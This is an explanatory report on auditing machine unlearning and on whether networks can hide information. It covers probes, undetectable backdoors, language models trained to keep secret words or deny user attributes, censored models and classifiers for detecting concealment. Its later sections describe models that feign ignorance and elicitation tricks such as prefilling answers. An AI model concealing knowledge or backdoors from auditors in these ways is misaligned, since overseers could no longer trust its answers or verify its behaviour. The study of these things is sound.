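Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that outputs aren't enough with a short construction. Take a tiny retrained network with one hidden unit, a, which counts a patient's admissions in the past year. Its risk score is 0.2 × a. The clinic's old network had two hidden units. One, b, depended on the patient's age, and the other, c, was 1 for patients whose details matched Ana's and 0 for everyone else. Now put all three units into one network and connect the old ones to the output by zero weights:

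risk = 0.2 × a + 0 × b + 0 × c

Ana had two admissions, so the combined network gives her a score of 0.4, the same as the retrained network does. The two networks also give the same score for every other possible patient. But unit c is still 1 when the combined network processes Ana's record, and the weights leading into c still encode a description of her.

The same construction works for networks of any size. Any score that an auditor computes from outputs alone must be the same for both networks, including accuracy on the forgotten records, the success of a membership inference test and the distance from a retrained network's predictions. But a classifier that reads the hidden layer can still find anything it could have found in the old network.

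When the forget set is a whole class, deleting that class's output unit is a much simpler edit with a similar effect. As in the earlier example with the digit 9, this reduces accuracy on the class to zero. It can't reduce accuracy on the other classes, and it leaves every hidden layer unchanged.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves a related theorem that a network can match the outputs of a retrained network on the whole dataset and still have different internal states. This is a weaker result, because different states need not contain anything about the forgotten data. For example, doubling the values of unit a and halving its output weight to 0.1 would change the states without restoring any information about Ana.

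The construction by Bhattacharjee and colleagues requires extra units, so outputs can be enough to check a deletion if the auditor knows the model's exact form. In the earlier ridge regression with three records, the model had one weight, w, which should be 8/6, or 4/3, after the deletion. An auditor who knows that the model predicts w × x can find w from one prediction. If the model predicts 4 for x = 3, then w is 4/3, as it should be.

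### What questions can reveal

An answer that reveals supposedly deleted material can be strong evidence that the deletion failed. One language model, for example, recited a 27-word sentence after unlearning. But it is hard to know which questions will draw out such an answer.

In *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) suggest changing a piece of information, along with everything it would normally affect, and checking whether the prediction changes. They removed smoking from the inputs of a heart-disease model and retrained it on partly artificial data. Two standard measures of how much a model relies on each input suggested that smoking no longer mattered. But when they changed a person's smoking status and adjusted blood pressure and body mass index to match, the predictions changed substantially.

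An average can also hide an effect. In a model of drug use, education seemed unimportant because it lowered the predicted risk through conscientiousness and raised it through extraversion, and the two nearly cancelled out. After body mass index was removed from the heart-disease model, it still had an indirect influence, which was much stronger for older people.

The researchers had retrained these models without the removed input, so the test detected what the other inputs reveal about that input, not a trace of deleted data. The method also needs at least a rough diagram of what causes what. Mazhar and Galhotra accept that passing every test would not prove that nothing remains.

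### How many questions it takes

To find out whether a deletion matches retraining, an auditor can try to tell the unlearned network from a retrained one. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, calculate how many questions this takes at a minimum. They assume that the auditor sees only one label per question, drawn at random according to the network's probabilities. They measure the difference between the networks by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

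D = average over the questions of: sum over the answers of p × ln(p / q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the retrained and the unlearned network give to an answer. If the networks always agree, D is zero. An auditor who wants to be wrong no more than a fraction α of the time, whichever network is being tested, needs at least

N = (1 − 2α) × ln((1 − α) / α) / D

questions. The top of this fraction is the divergence between the auditor's verdicts on the two networks at that error rate. The auditor works out the verdict from the answers, so by a version of the data-processing inequality the verdicts can't differ more than the answers do. Each independent answer adds D to the total, on average.

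For an error rate of one in 1,000, the numerator is about 6.9, so the auditor needs at least 69 questions if D is 0.1 and 138 if D is 0.05. Suppose the retrained network gives every patient a 50% chance of returning and the unlearned one gives 60%. D is then about 0.02, and the auditor needs at least 338 questions. If the unlearned network gives 55% instead, the minimum is 1,372, so halving the gap between the predictions roughly quadruples the number of questions.

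Dine and Furon also measured D for networks that sort photographs into vehicles and animals, after trying to make them forget airplanes. Putting their measurements into the formula gives these minimums for an error rate of one in 1,000:

| Network compared with a retrained one | Airplanes labelled as vehicles | D on airplanes | Fewest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 100% | 5.0 | 2 |
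| Further training on retained data | 95.7% | 2.7 | 3 |
| SalUn | 0.8% | 7.0 | 1 |
| Dine and Furon's closest method | 61.9% | 0.48 | 15 |
| Another retrained network | 59.1% | 0.010 | 690 |

A network trained without images of airplanes still classifies most airplanes as vehicles, presumably because they look more like cars and ships than like animals. The unlearning method SalUn made a network classify almost all of them as animals, which left it further from a retrained network than it was before unlearning.

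The closest method leaves the original network unchanged and corrects its outputs, using a statistical estimate of how retraining would change them. This is a practical case of what the theorem describes, because the outputs come much closer to those of a retrained network while the internal states do not change.

Even two retrained networks differ slightly, so an auditor who asks enough questions can tell them apart. Telling an unlearned network apart from a retrained one is therefore evidence of a faulty deletion only if it is easier than telling two retrained networks apart.

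The formula gives a minimum, so a real auditor may need more questions, though one who sees the probabilities as well as the label may need far fewer. D is also an average, so it can be low even when one record has a high divergence. If D averages 0.05 over 100 forgotten records, the networks might agree perfectly on 99 of them and have a divergence of 5 on the last. Dine and Furon warn that a few records may remain perfectly identifiable for this reason, and Ana's could be one of them.

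### Why a probe should not score zero

Researchers often examine a network with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train on the network's internal states to find out what can be read from them. If a probe can recognise 3s after a deletion, that does not prove the deletion failed, because a probe may also be able to recognise them in a network that has never seen a 3. Such a network has still learned about curves from other digits, and its internal states for a 3 may differ enough from those for a 2 or an 8 for a probe to learn the difference.

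Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore compare the unlearned network with retrained ones. They train several networks without the forget set, each from different random weights. They then fit the same kind of probe to every network at each layer and record a score, such as how well the probe separates forgotten from retained data. For each layer,

ProbeGap = | score of the unlearned network − average score of the retrained networks |

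They report this score together with the range of scores from the retrained networks. Suppose the probe recognises the forgotten class 70% to 76% of the time in the retrained networks. If it scores 95% in the unlearned network, the method has probably hidden the class rather than removed it. A score of 73% matches retraining, and a score of 40% means the method has erased too much.

Erasing too much can identify the deleted data. One method that Bhattacharjee and colleagues study removes the directions in which the forgotten records' states stand out most from the others. If the clinic used it on Ana's record alone, her record's state at the edited layer would equal the average of the retained patients' states. Almost no real patient's state is exactly average, so her record would be easy to pick out.

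An experiment with handwritten digits used 14 methods to make a small network forget the digit 3 and compared the results with five retrained networks. Almost every method reduced accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less, so the outputs could not be used to rank them. Deleting the output unit left every probe score unchanged. After unlearning by gradient steps, a new last layer could relearn the 3 better than it could on the retrained networks. Methods that removed directions scored below the retrained networks' range. No heuristic method scored within that range on every probe.

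That last result is weaker than it sounds, because five networks give only a rough idea of the range. On any one probe, a sixth retrained network has a one-in-three chance of scoring outside the range of the first five, even though its deletion is perfect.

### Unlearned networks against ten retrained ones

Yong and colleagues removed one class from a network trained on CIFAR-10. They used ten retrained networks, and an eleventh as a control to see how often a correct deletion would fail the test. One of their measures, centered kernel alignment, calculates how similar a network's internal states are for each pair of images. It then compares these similarities between two networks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the ten retrained networks, the score ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84 for images of the forgotten class.

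| Network | Accuracy on forgotten class | Accuracy on other classes | Average similarity to retrained networks, forgotten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.35% | 0.580 |
| Control (retrained) | 0% | 98.74% | 0.800 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.36% | 0.627 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.39% | 0.603 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 98.98% | 0.517 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.87% | 0.087 |

All four unlearning methods in the table have excellent accuracy scores, but SCRUB and Amnesiac left the network less similar to a retrained one, by this measure, than it was before unlearning. Yong and colleagues tested seven methods on six measures, and 40 of the 42 results were clearly outside the range for retrained networks. The other two, both for POUR-P, were inconclusive. The control was inside the range on five measures and inconclusive on the sixth.

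A result outside the range doesn't necessarily mean that the network has kept the forgotten class. When the researchers trained some of the networks on five images of the class, the ones unlearned with SSD recognised it again after 25 to 35 passes. Seven of the ten retrained networks took 44 to 48 passes, and the other three never recognised it. SSD had therefore probably left something useful behind. Of the four methods in the table, Amnesiac produced networks that were by far the least similar to the retrained ones, but they did not relearn the class in any of three runs. Their low similarity may be a sign of damage rather than of hidden knowledge. Yong and colleagues take a result inside the range to mean only that the test found no sign of a problem.

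These comparisons are useful for testing an unlearning method in the laboratory, but they make little sense as a check on a single deletion, because a clinic that has retrained five or ten networks without Ana's record can use one of those instead.

### Comparing the network with its old version

Zhou and colleagues avoid retraining by comparing the network before and after the deletion. The auditor runs both versions on the forgotten records and on an equal number of similar retained ones. Four measurements show how each record's internal states have changed:

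- which units respond most strongly
- how far the state has moved
- whether its nearest neighbours are still the same records
- whether it is still close to other records of its class

If the states of the forgotten records have changed much more than those of the retained ones, the owner has probably acted on the request. The auditor shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times and repeats the comparison to find out how large a difference could arise by chance. The network passes if at least two of the four measurements show a clear effect.

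This check was 98.9% accurate when the deletion request covered a whole class or person and 94.9% accurate when it covered a random tenth of the training data. Checks based only on outputs accepted about 97% of submissions whose internal representations had not changed.

These accuracy figures count the check as correct when it accepts a network unlearned with any of six methods, two exact and four heuristic. When whole classes were deleted, the check accepted about 99% of the networks unlearned with SalUn, the method that left backdoor triggers in earlier layers and let deleted classes come back. The check can therefore show that a network has changed in response to a request, but not that the information is gone.

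A partial deletion can also pass. In one test, Zhou and colleagues retrained networks without some of the records covered by a deletion request but kept the rest in the training data. The check accepted 6.8% of the networks when a quarter of a class was left out and 84.2% when three-quarters was left out, even though the second group had still trained on the remaining quarter. The check does reject some changes that are not deletions. When the researchers trained a network further on the records it was supposed to forget, which strengthened its memory of them, the check rejected it 96.8% of the time for requests to delete a class and 92.9% of the time for requests to delete random records.

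The check would not work for Ana's record alone. With one forgotten and one retained record, there are only two ways to assign the labels, too few to show what could happen by chance. The clinic would also have to keep the old network, including whatever it had learned from her, until the audit ended.

The auditor doesn't need the weights, but does need software that reports the internal states accurately. Zhou and colleagues assume that the reported states come from the submitted network, and their method doesn't cover fabricated readings.

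### Information that a probe can miss

When testing the deletion of whole classes, Zhou and colleagues examine only the layer just before the output. A deletion method could change that layer and leave information in earlier ones, as the backdoor experiments showed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend reporting a result for every layer, because one layer can appear free of the deleted information while neighbouring layers still show traces of it.

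In their experiment with digits, they removed the most informative directions from one layer. A linear probe there could then explain only 1.4% of the variation between forgotten and retained images, but the same kind of probe could explain 46% one layer later. The later layer computes its states from the edited one and could not have gained information about which images were forgotten, so that information must still have been in the edited layer, in a form the linear probe could not read.

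For example, suppose a unit's value is 0 for every retained record and either −1 or +1, equally often, for forgotten ones. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe fitted by least squares finds no difference. A rule that labels every record above 0.5 as forgotten identifies half the forgotten records, and is right 75% of the time if the groups are the same size. Squaring the value separates the groups perfectly, giving 0 for every retained record and 1 for every forgotten one. The network's next layer can do much the same with one unit that responds to positive values and another that responds to negative ones.

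An auditor can use more powerful probes, but some will always remain untried. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore say that a small ProbeGap is not a certificate against all probes. Exact unlearning avoids this problem because every possible probe has the same chance of any given score on the unlearned network as on a retrained one. But to be sure that the unlearning was exact, the auditor would have to know how the clinic computed the weights.

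## Can a network conceal what it has learned?

Weights can contain information in a form that no feasible amount of computation can read, so a better probe will not always find what an auditor's first probe missed.

### A secret that nobody can read from the weights

Websites have a similar problem with passwords. A site has to recognise the right password without revealing it to a thief who copies the site's files. The site therefore stores only a scrambled form of the password. When someone logs in, it scrambles what they typed and compares the result with the stored form. The scrambling uses a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse.

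A neural network can do the same, because it can compute any fixed circuit of logic gates. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a unit that outputs

max(0, a + b − 1)

gives 1 only when both are 1. This is an AND gate, and 1 − a is a NOT gate. Every other gate is a combination of these two, and a one-way function for inputs of a fixed length is a long but finite chain of gates. An engineer can therefore set the weights by hand so that the network scrambles whatever a user types, compares it with a stored value and outputs 1 if they match. Someone who has the weights can see every gate and the stored value, but not the password.

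They can still guess. If the password is a four-digit code, they only have to run the network on 10,000 codes. But a random 128-bit secret has

2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38

possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 3.4 × 10^26 seconds, or 10^19 years.

Even so, the weights contain the whole secret. If the stored value is 256 bits long, almost certainly only one 128-bit secret matches it, and an observer with unlimited computing power could find that secret. The mutual information between the secret and the weights is therefore about 128 bits, the same as if the engineer had stored the secret openly.

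Scrambling protects only what is hard to guess. If the clinic stored Ana's diagnosis in scrambled form, an attacker could scramble every diagnosis in a medical handbook and look for a match. The clinic could instead encrypt her record with a random key and store the result in the network's weights. A fixed circuit can also perform decryption, so the network could output the record to anyone who typed in the key. A dishonest clinic could tell Ana it had deleted her record while keeping it this way.

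Therefore, if one-way functions exist, someone who has the weights cannot always read what a network contains. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Croucher treats this question as open in *Pope Francis Saw the ‘Gates of Hell.’*, a Newsweek article from November 2026, and cites a 2019 poll in which 88% of respondents expected the answer to be no. Even a proof of that answer might not show that one-way functions exist, because a problem can be hard in rare cases and easy in typical ones.

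Assuming that a particular scrambling function is secure is riskier than assuming that at least one secure function exists. In December 2026, *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the US National Security Agency had urged government bodies and businesses to upgrade their encryption immediately. AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems, though government agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A weakness in one function would expose any network built on it, but the argument requires only one secure function.

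### Whether training could produce such a secret

The password network is a construction by hand, and whether ordinary training produces anything like it is a separate question.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under cryptographic assumptions, a neural network can contain planted behaviour that no efficient test can detect. For certain kinds of network, this holds even when the tester has all the weights and the training data.

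In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) gave the inspector an easier task, which is to decide whether one given input triggers hidden behaviour, using a full description of the model. With unlimited computing power, success depends on how varied the possible models are and how rarely the hidden behaviour occurs. With realistic computing power, the inspector can succeed for any class of models that can be learned efficiently from examples, but under cryptographic assumptions the task is infeasible for circuits in general.

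Training a model restricts an attacker more than building one by hand. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who teaches a model a hidden rule only through the labels on its training examples. The attacker's training run is a way of learning the rule from examples, so an auditor with equally many labelled examples can repeat it and recover the rule just as well. If no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, the attacker can't train it into the model this way either.

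Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on the number at a single position, and the other on a weighted sum of all 16. For the first rule, the attacker's models reached 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the auditor's models reached 85% to 93%. For the second, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples for the second rule without learning the rule.

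This helps an auditor only if labelled examples are available. If a model responds to a single password, the auditor would already need that password to have an example of the right input. The theorem also doesn't cover weights set by hand.

### Models trained to keep a word secret

Experiments on language models have so far used secrets much simpler than encrypted records. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (May 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo. Each version gives hints about its own secret word but never says it, even if the player guesses correctly. The training conversations contained hints and wrong guesses but not the word, so each version could learn its word only by inferring what the hints had in common.

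The researchers then tried to find the words, with ten attempts per model for each method:

| Method | Models whose word came out at least once | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, before any hints | 15% | 2% |
| Starting the answer after three rounds of hints | 70% | 57.5% |
| Giving the hints to another language model | 95% | 54.5% |
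| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

The last two methods read the model's internal states while it gives hints. The *logit lens* applies the model's final step to a state from an earlier layer, which produces probabilities for the next word. The researchers ignored words that the model had used. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks a state down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In the model whose word was "smile", the feature for smiling was strongly active in many places, although the model never wrote the word.

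The most successful method needed only the hints, which are meant to help someone guess. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that the method would work on a model concealing an objective.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, October 2025) added two kinds of secret that are harder to guess. One model received a coded instruction with each question, such as an instruction to use only capital letters, and followed it without disclosing it. Another learned from 500 examples to answer as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man) while denying that it had this information. The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. It had five guesses at the coded instruction and one at the other secrets.

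Direct questions usually produced a refusal. The auditor did much better when it wrote the beginning of the model's answer or had the model continue the user's side of the conversation. These methods revealed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, although a random guess at the gender would be right half the time. With the Taboo models, nearly every method did poorly on direct questions. Asking for the word in another language while starting the answer for the model worked notably better, perhaps because the training had mainly suppressed the English word.

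Reading internal states helped, but less than these tricks did. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may be in the weights but not in the internal states for that question. An auditor who reads only those states would miss it.

An earlier draft of the October study made these methods look better than they were. The researchers had trained the Taboo and gender models only on conversations related to the secret, which left unusually strong traces of it in the models' internal states. They later mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations. The May experiment also used only conversations from the game, so its figures for the logit lens and the autoencoder may be too high.

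All these secrets came from a single round of extra training, and the researchers suggest that a person might uncover them just by talking to the model for longer. Secrets that arise over several stages of training might be spread more widely through the weights and harder to extract.

### Facts that developers trained models to withhold

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied models that their developers had already trained to withhold information. Chinese language models often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or give false answers. The researchers compiled 90 questions on 12 such subjects and more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention. They asked two Qwen3 models each question ten times.

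Three approaches were among the most effective:

- having the model continue a plain text, without the formatting that marks a chat
- putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt
- training the model further on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with the censored subjects

Over ten answers, the smaller model, with 8 billion weights, normally revealed 26% of the facts, but 73% after the honesty training. Neither the training examples nor the prompts contained these facts, so they must already have been in the model's weights.

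Some of these methods may work by disrupting concealment rather than encouraging honesty. Even unrelated small talk in the prompt and further training on one ordinary set of chat examples made the answers more truthful. The first two approaches also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. But having the model continue the user's side of the conversation, which had been very effective in October, made the Qwen3 models' answers less truthful.

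The censored models could also identify their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the censored models judged it almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking a model to confess was less reliable. The smaller model confessed to errors more often after true answers than after false ones.

No technique removed all false answers. The remaining ones don't show that the model was still hiding facts, since it may never have learned some of those facts. The researchers had also favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over questions that the models always refused, so the sample is weaker evidence about facts that a model never reveals.

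### Detecting concealment on an unknown subject

In these studies the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) asked whether an auditor could tell that a model was hiding something without knowing the subject. They made language models feign ignorance of one subject, such as athletes or wars, through further training or an instruction in the prompt. They had these models and honest ones write short stories on unrelated themes, and trained a classifier to identify which kind of model wrote each story.

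The classifier detected concealment with over 95% accuracy in models that had been trained to conceal their knowledge, even when it had not seen the models or subjects before. Concealment was much harder to detect in models that had been prompted to do it. Accuracy reached at most 73% when the classifier had learned from the same model's stories, and detection usually failed with new models and subjects.

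Concealment by prompt was even harder to detect in larger models. In a family of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, the classifier's accuracy fell as model size increased. For Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier did no better than chance, even when it was trained on the same model. Using a larger classifier did not help. Concealment by training was easy to detect at every size tested.

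The high scores for concealment by training may be due more to damage to the models than to secrecy. The models trained to conceal wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, averaging 228 different three-word sequences per story compared with 314 for models prompted to conceal. Ten computer science students judged some of the stories and were right 70% of the time for concealment by training and 64% for concealment by prompt, but they often disagreed with one another.

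The failures on large models show the limits of classifiers that see only the outputs. If the concealment comes from a prompt, an auditor who has the weights can get around it by running the model without the prompt, as Ashok and colleagues recommend. Removing a prompt would not undo concealment that was trained into the weights.

### A secret that shapes a story

Holtzman and West (2026) found in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that large models reveal more when the reader knows what to look for. They put a secret word in the prompts of seven models, told the models not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared, but when it was "violin", one story described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant", and when it was "lighthouse", another followed an old man up a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

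To measure such leaks, they showed a second copy of the model two stories, each written with a different secret word in the prompt, and asked which story matched a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They repeated the test with stories written under a stronger instruction to avoid every theme and image connected with the word. In a harder test, the second copy saw one story written under the first instruction and had up to 20 attempts to name the word.

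| Model | Right story, told not to reveal | Right story, told to avoid the theme | Exact word named, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

A score well below 50% also reveals information about the secret. With the stronger instruction, GPT-5.4 avoided the theme so thoroughly that the reader chose the wrong story more than 90% of the time. Anyone who knew this could reverse the choice and be right more than 90% of the time. When told to avoid the theme, Sonnet set most of its stories in a lighthouse, unless the secret was "lighthouse", in which case it wrote about a hospital waiting room.

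But a reader can reverse the choice only if they know that the writer was avoiding the word. Readers told to look for suspicious gaps did better than chance on only two of the six models tested this way. Readers also named the word itself less often under the stronger instruction, in 2 of 210 trials compared with 45 of 210 under the first.

Other models could also identify the word behind some of the stories. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to the right word 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did. Other models did poorly on GPT-5.4's stories, with Opus right 43% of the time and DeepSeek 50%. Leakage also depended on model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights showed none, while the 70-billion version scored 84%.

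Ashok and colleagues used a different test when they found that traces fade as models grow, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Holtzman and West gave the reader the secret word and asked which story it fitted. Ashok and colleagues gave the classifier no subject and asked whether the model was hiding anything. A larger model may write better stories about the sea when "lighthouse" is in its prompt, and those stories would not look suspicious to someone who doesn't know the secret.

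Short jokes leaked nothing about the secret word, with scores between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Most models' essays also leaked little. Telling the model to concentrate on a different word also helped conceal the secret. Llama 4's score for the real secret fell to 51%, while the decoy word leaked at 71%.

These secrets were single words with obvious associations. Four of the five models tested with randomly chosen nouns still leaked, but less, with scores of 60% to 70%. A random 128-bit key has no theme that could influence a story, so these results say little about whether a model would leak one. (Someone with the internal states for every position could recover the prompt directly, because those states identify the text.)

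### Why leaks do not amount to a theorem

Holtzman and West conclude that leakage of this kind appears inevitable, although their own short jokes are an exception. A model's answers reveal nothing about its secret if they would be the same whatever the secret was, and such a model can still be useful. The Taboo models couldn't keep their secrets this way, because a hint about a word has to depend on the word.

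A proof that networks can't conceal information would have to show that every possible network leaks information to an observer with realistic computing power. If one-way functions exist, the password network is a counterexample, regardless of how many language models leak.

The secrets in these experiments are also not chosen at random, because researchers can measure how often a method works only if they already know the answer. They plant the secret themselves or choose facts they can check elsewhere, so the results exclude secrets that nobody suspects.

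*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about secrecy in language models, but the theorem concerns a different problem. A chatbot has to choose a secret word and answer guesses about its letters. It has no private memory, so each reply can depend only on the visible conversation. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The right reply is yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "car". The chatbot sees the same conversation in both cases, so it can't give the right reply in both. It therefore can't commit to a word it has just chosen while the conversation still fits more than one word.

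Baldelli and colleagues tested this by copying an unfinished game several times and asking about a different possible word in each copy. Standard chatbots, whatever their size, did not consistently confirm one word and reject the others. They became consistent when given private notes that they could carry from one turn to the next.

Holtzman and West cite this theorem as a theoretical foundation for their results, but it doesn't apply to their experiment. Their models had the secret word in a prompt that the reader never saw, which serves the same purpose as private notes. The theorem also doesn't cover a secret stored in the weights. A Taboo model has the same word in every game, so it can answer consistently without choosing a new one.
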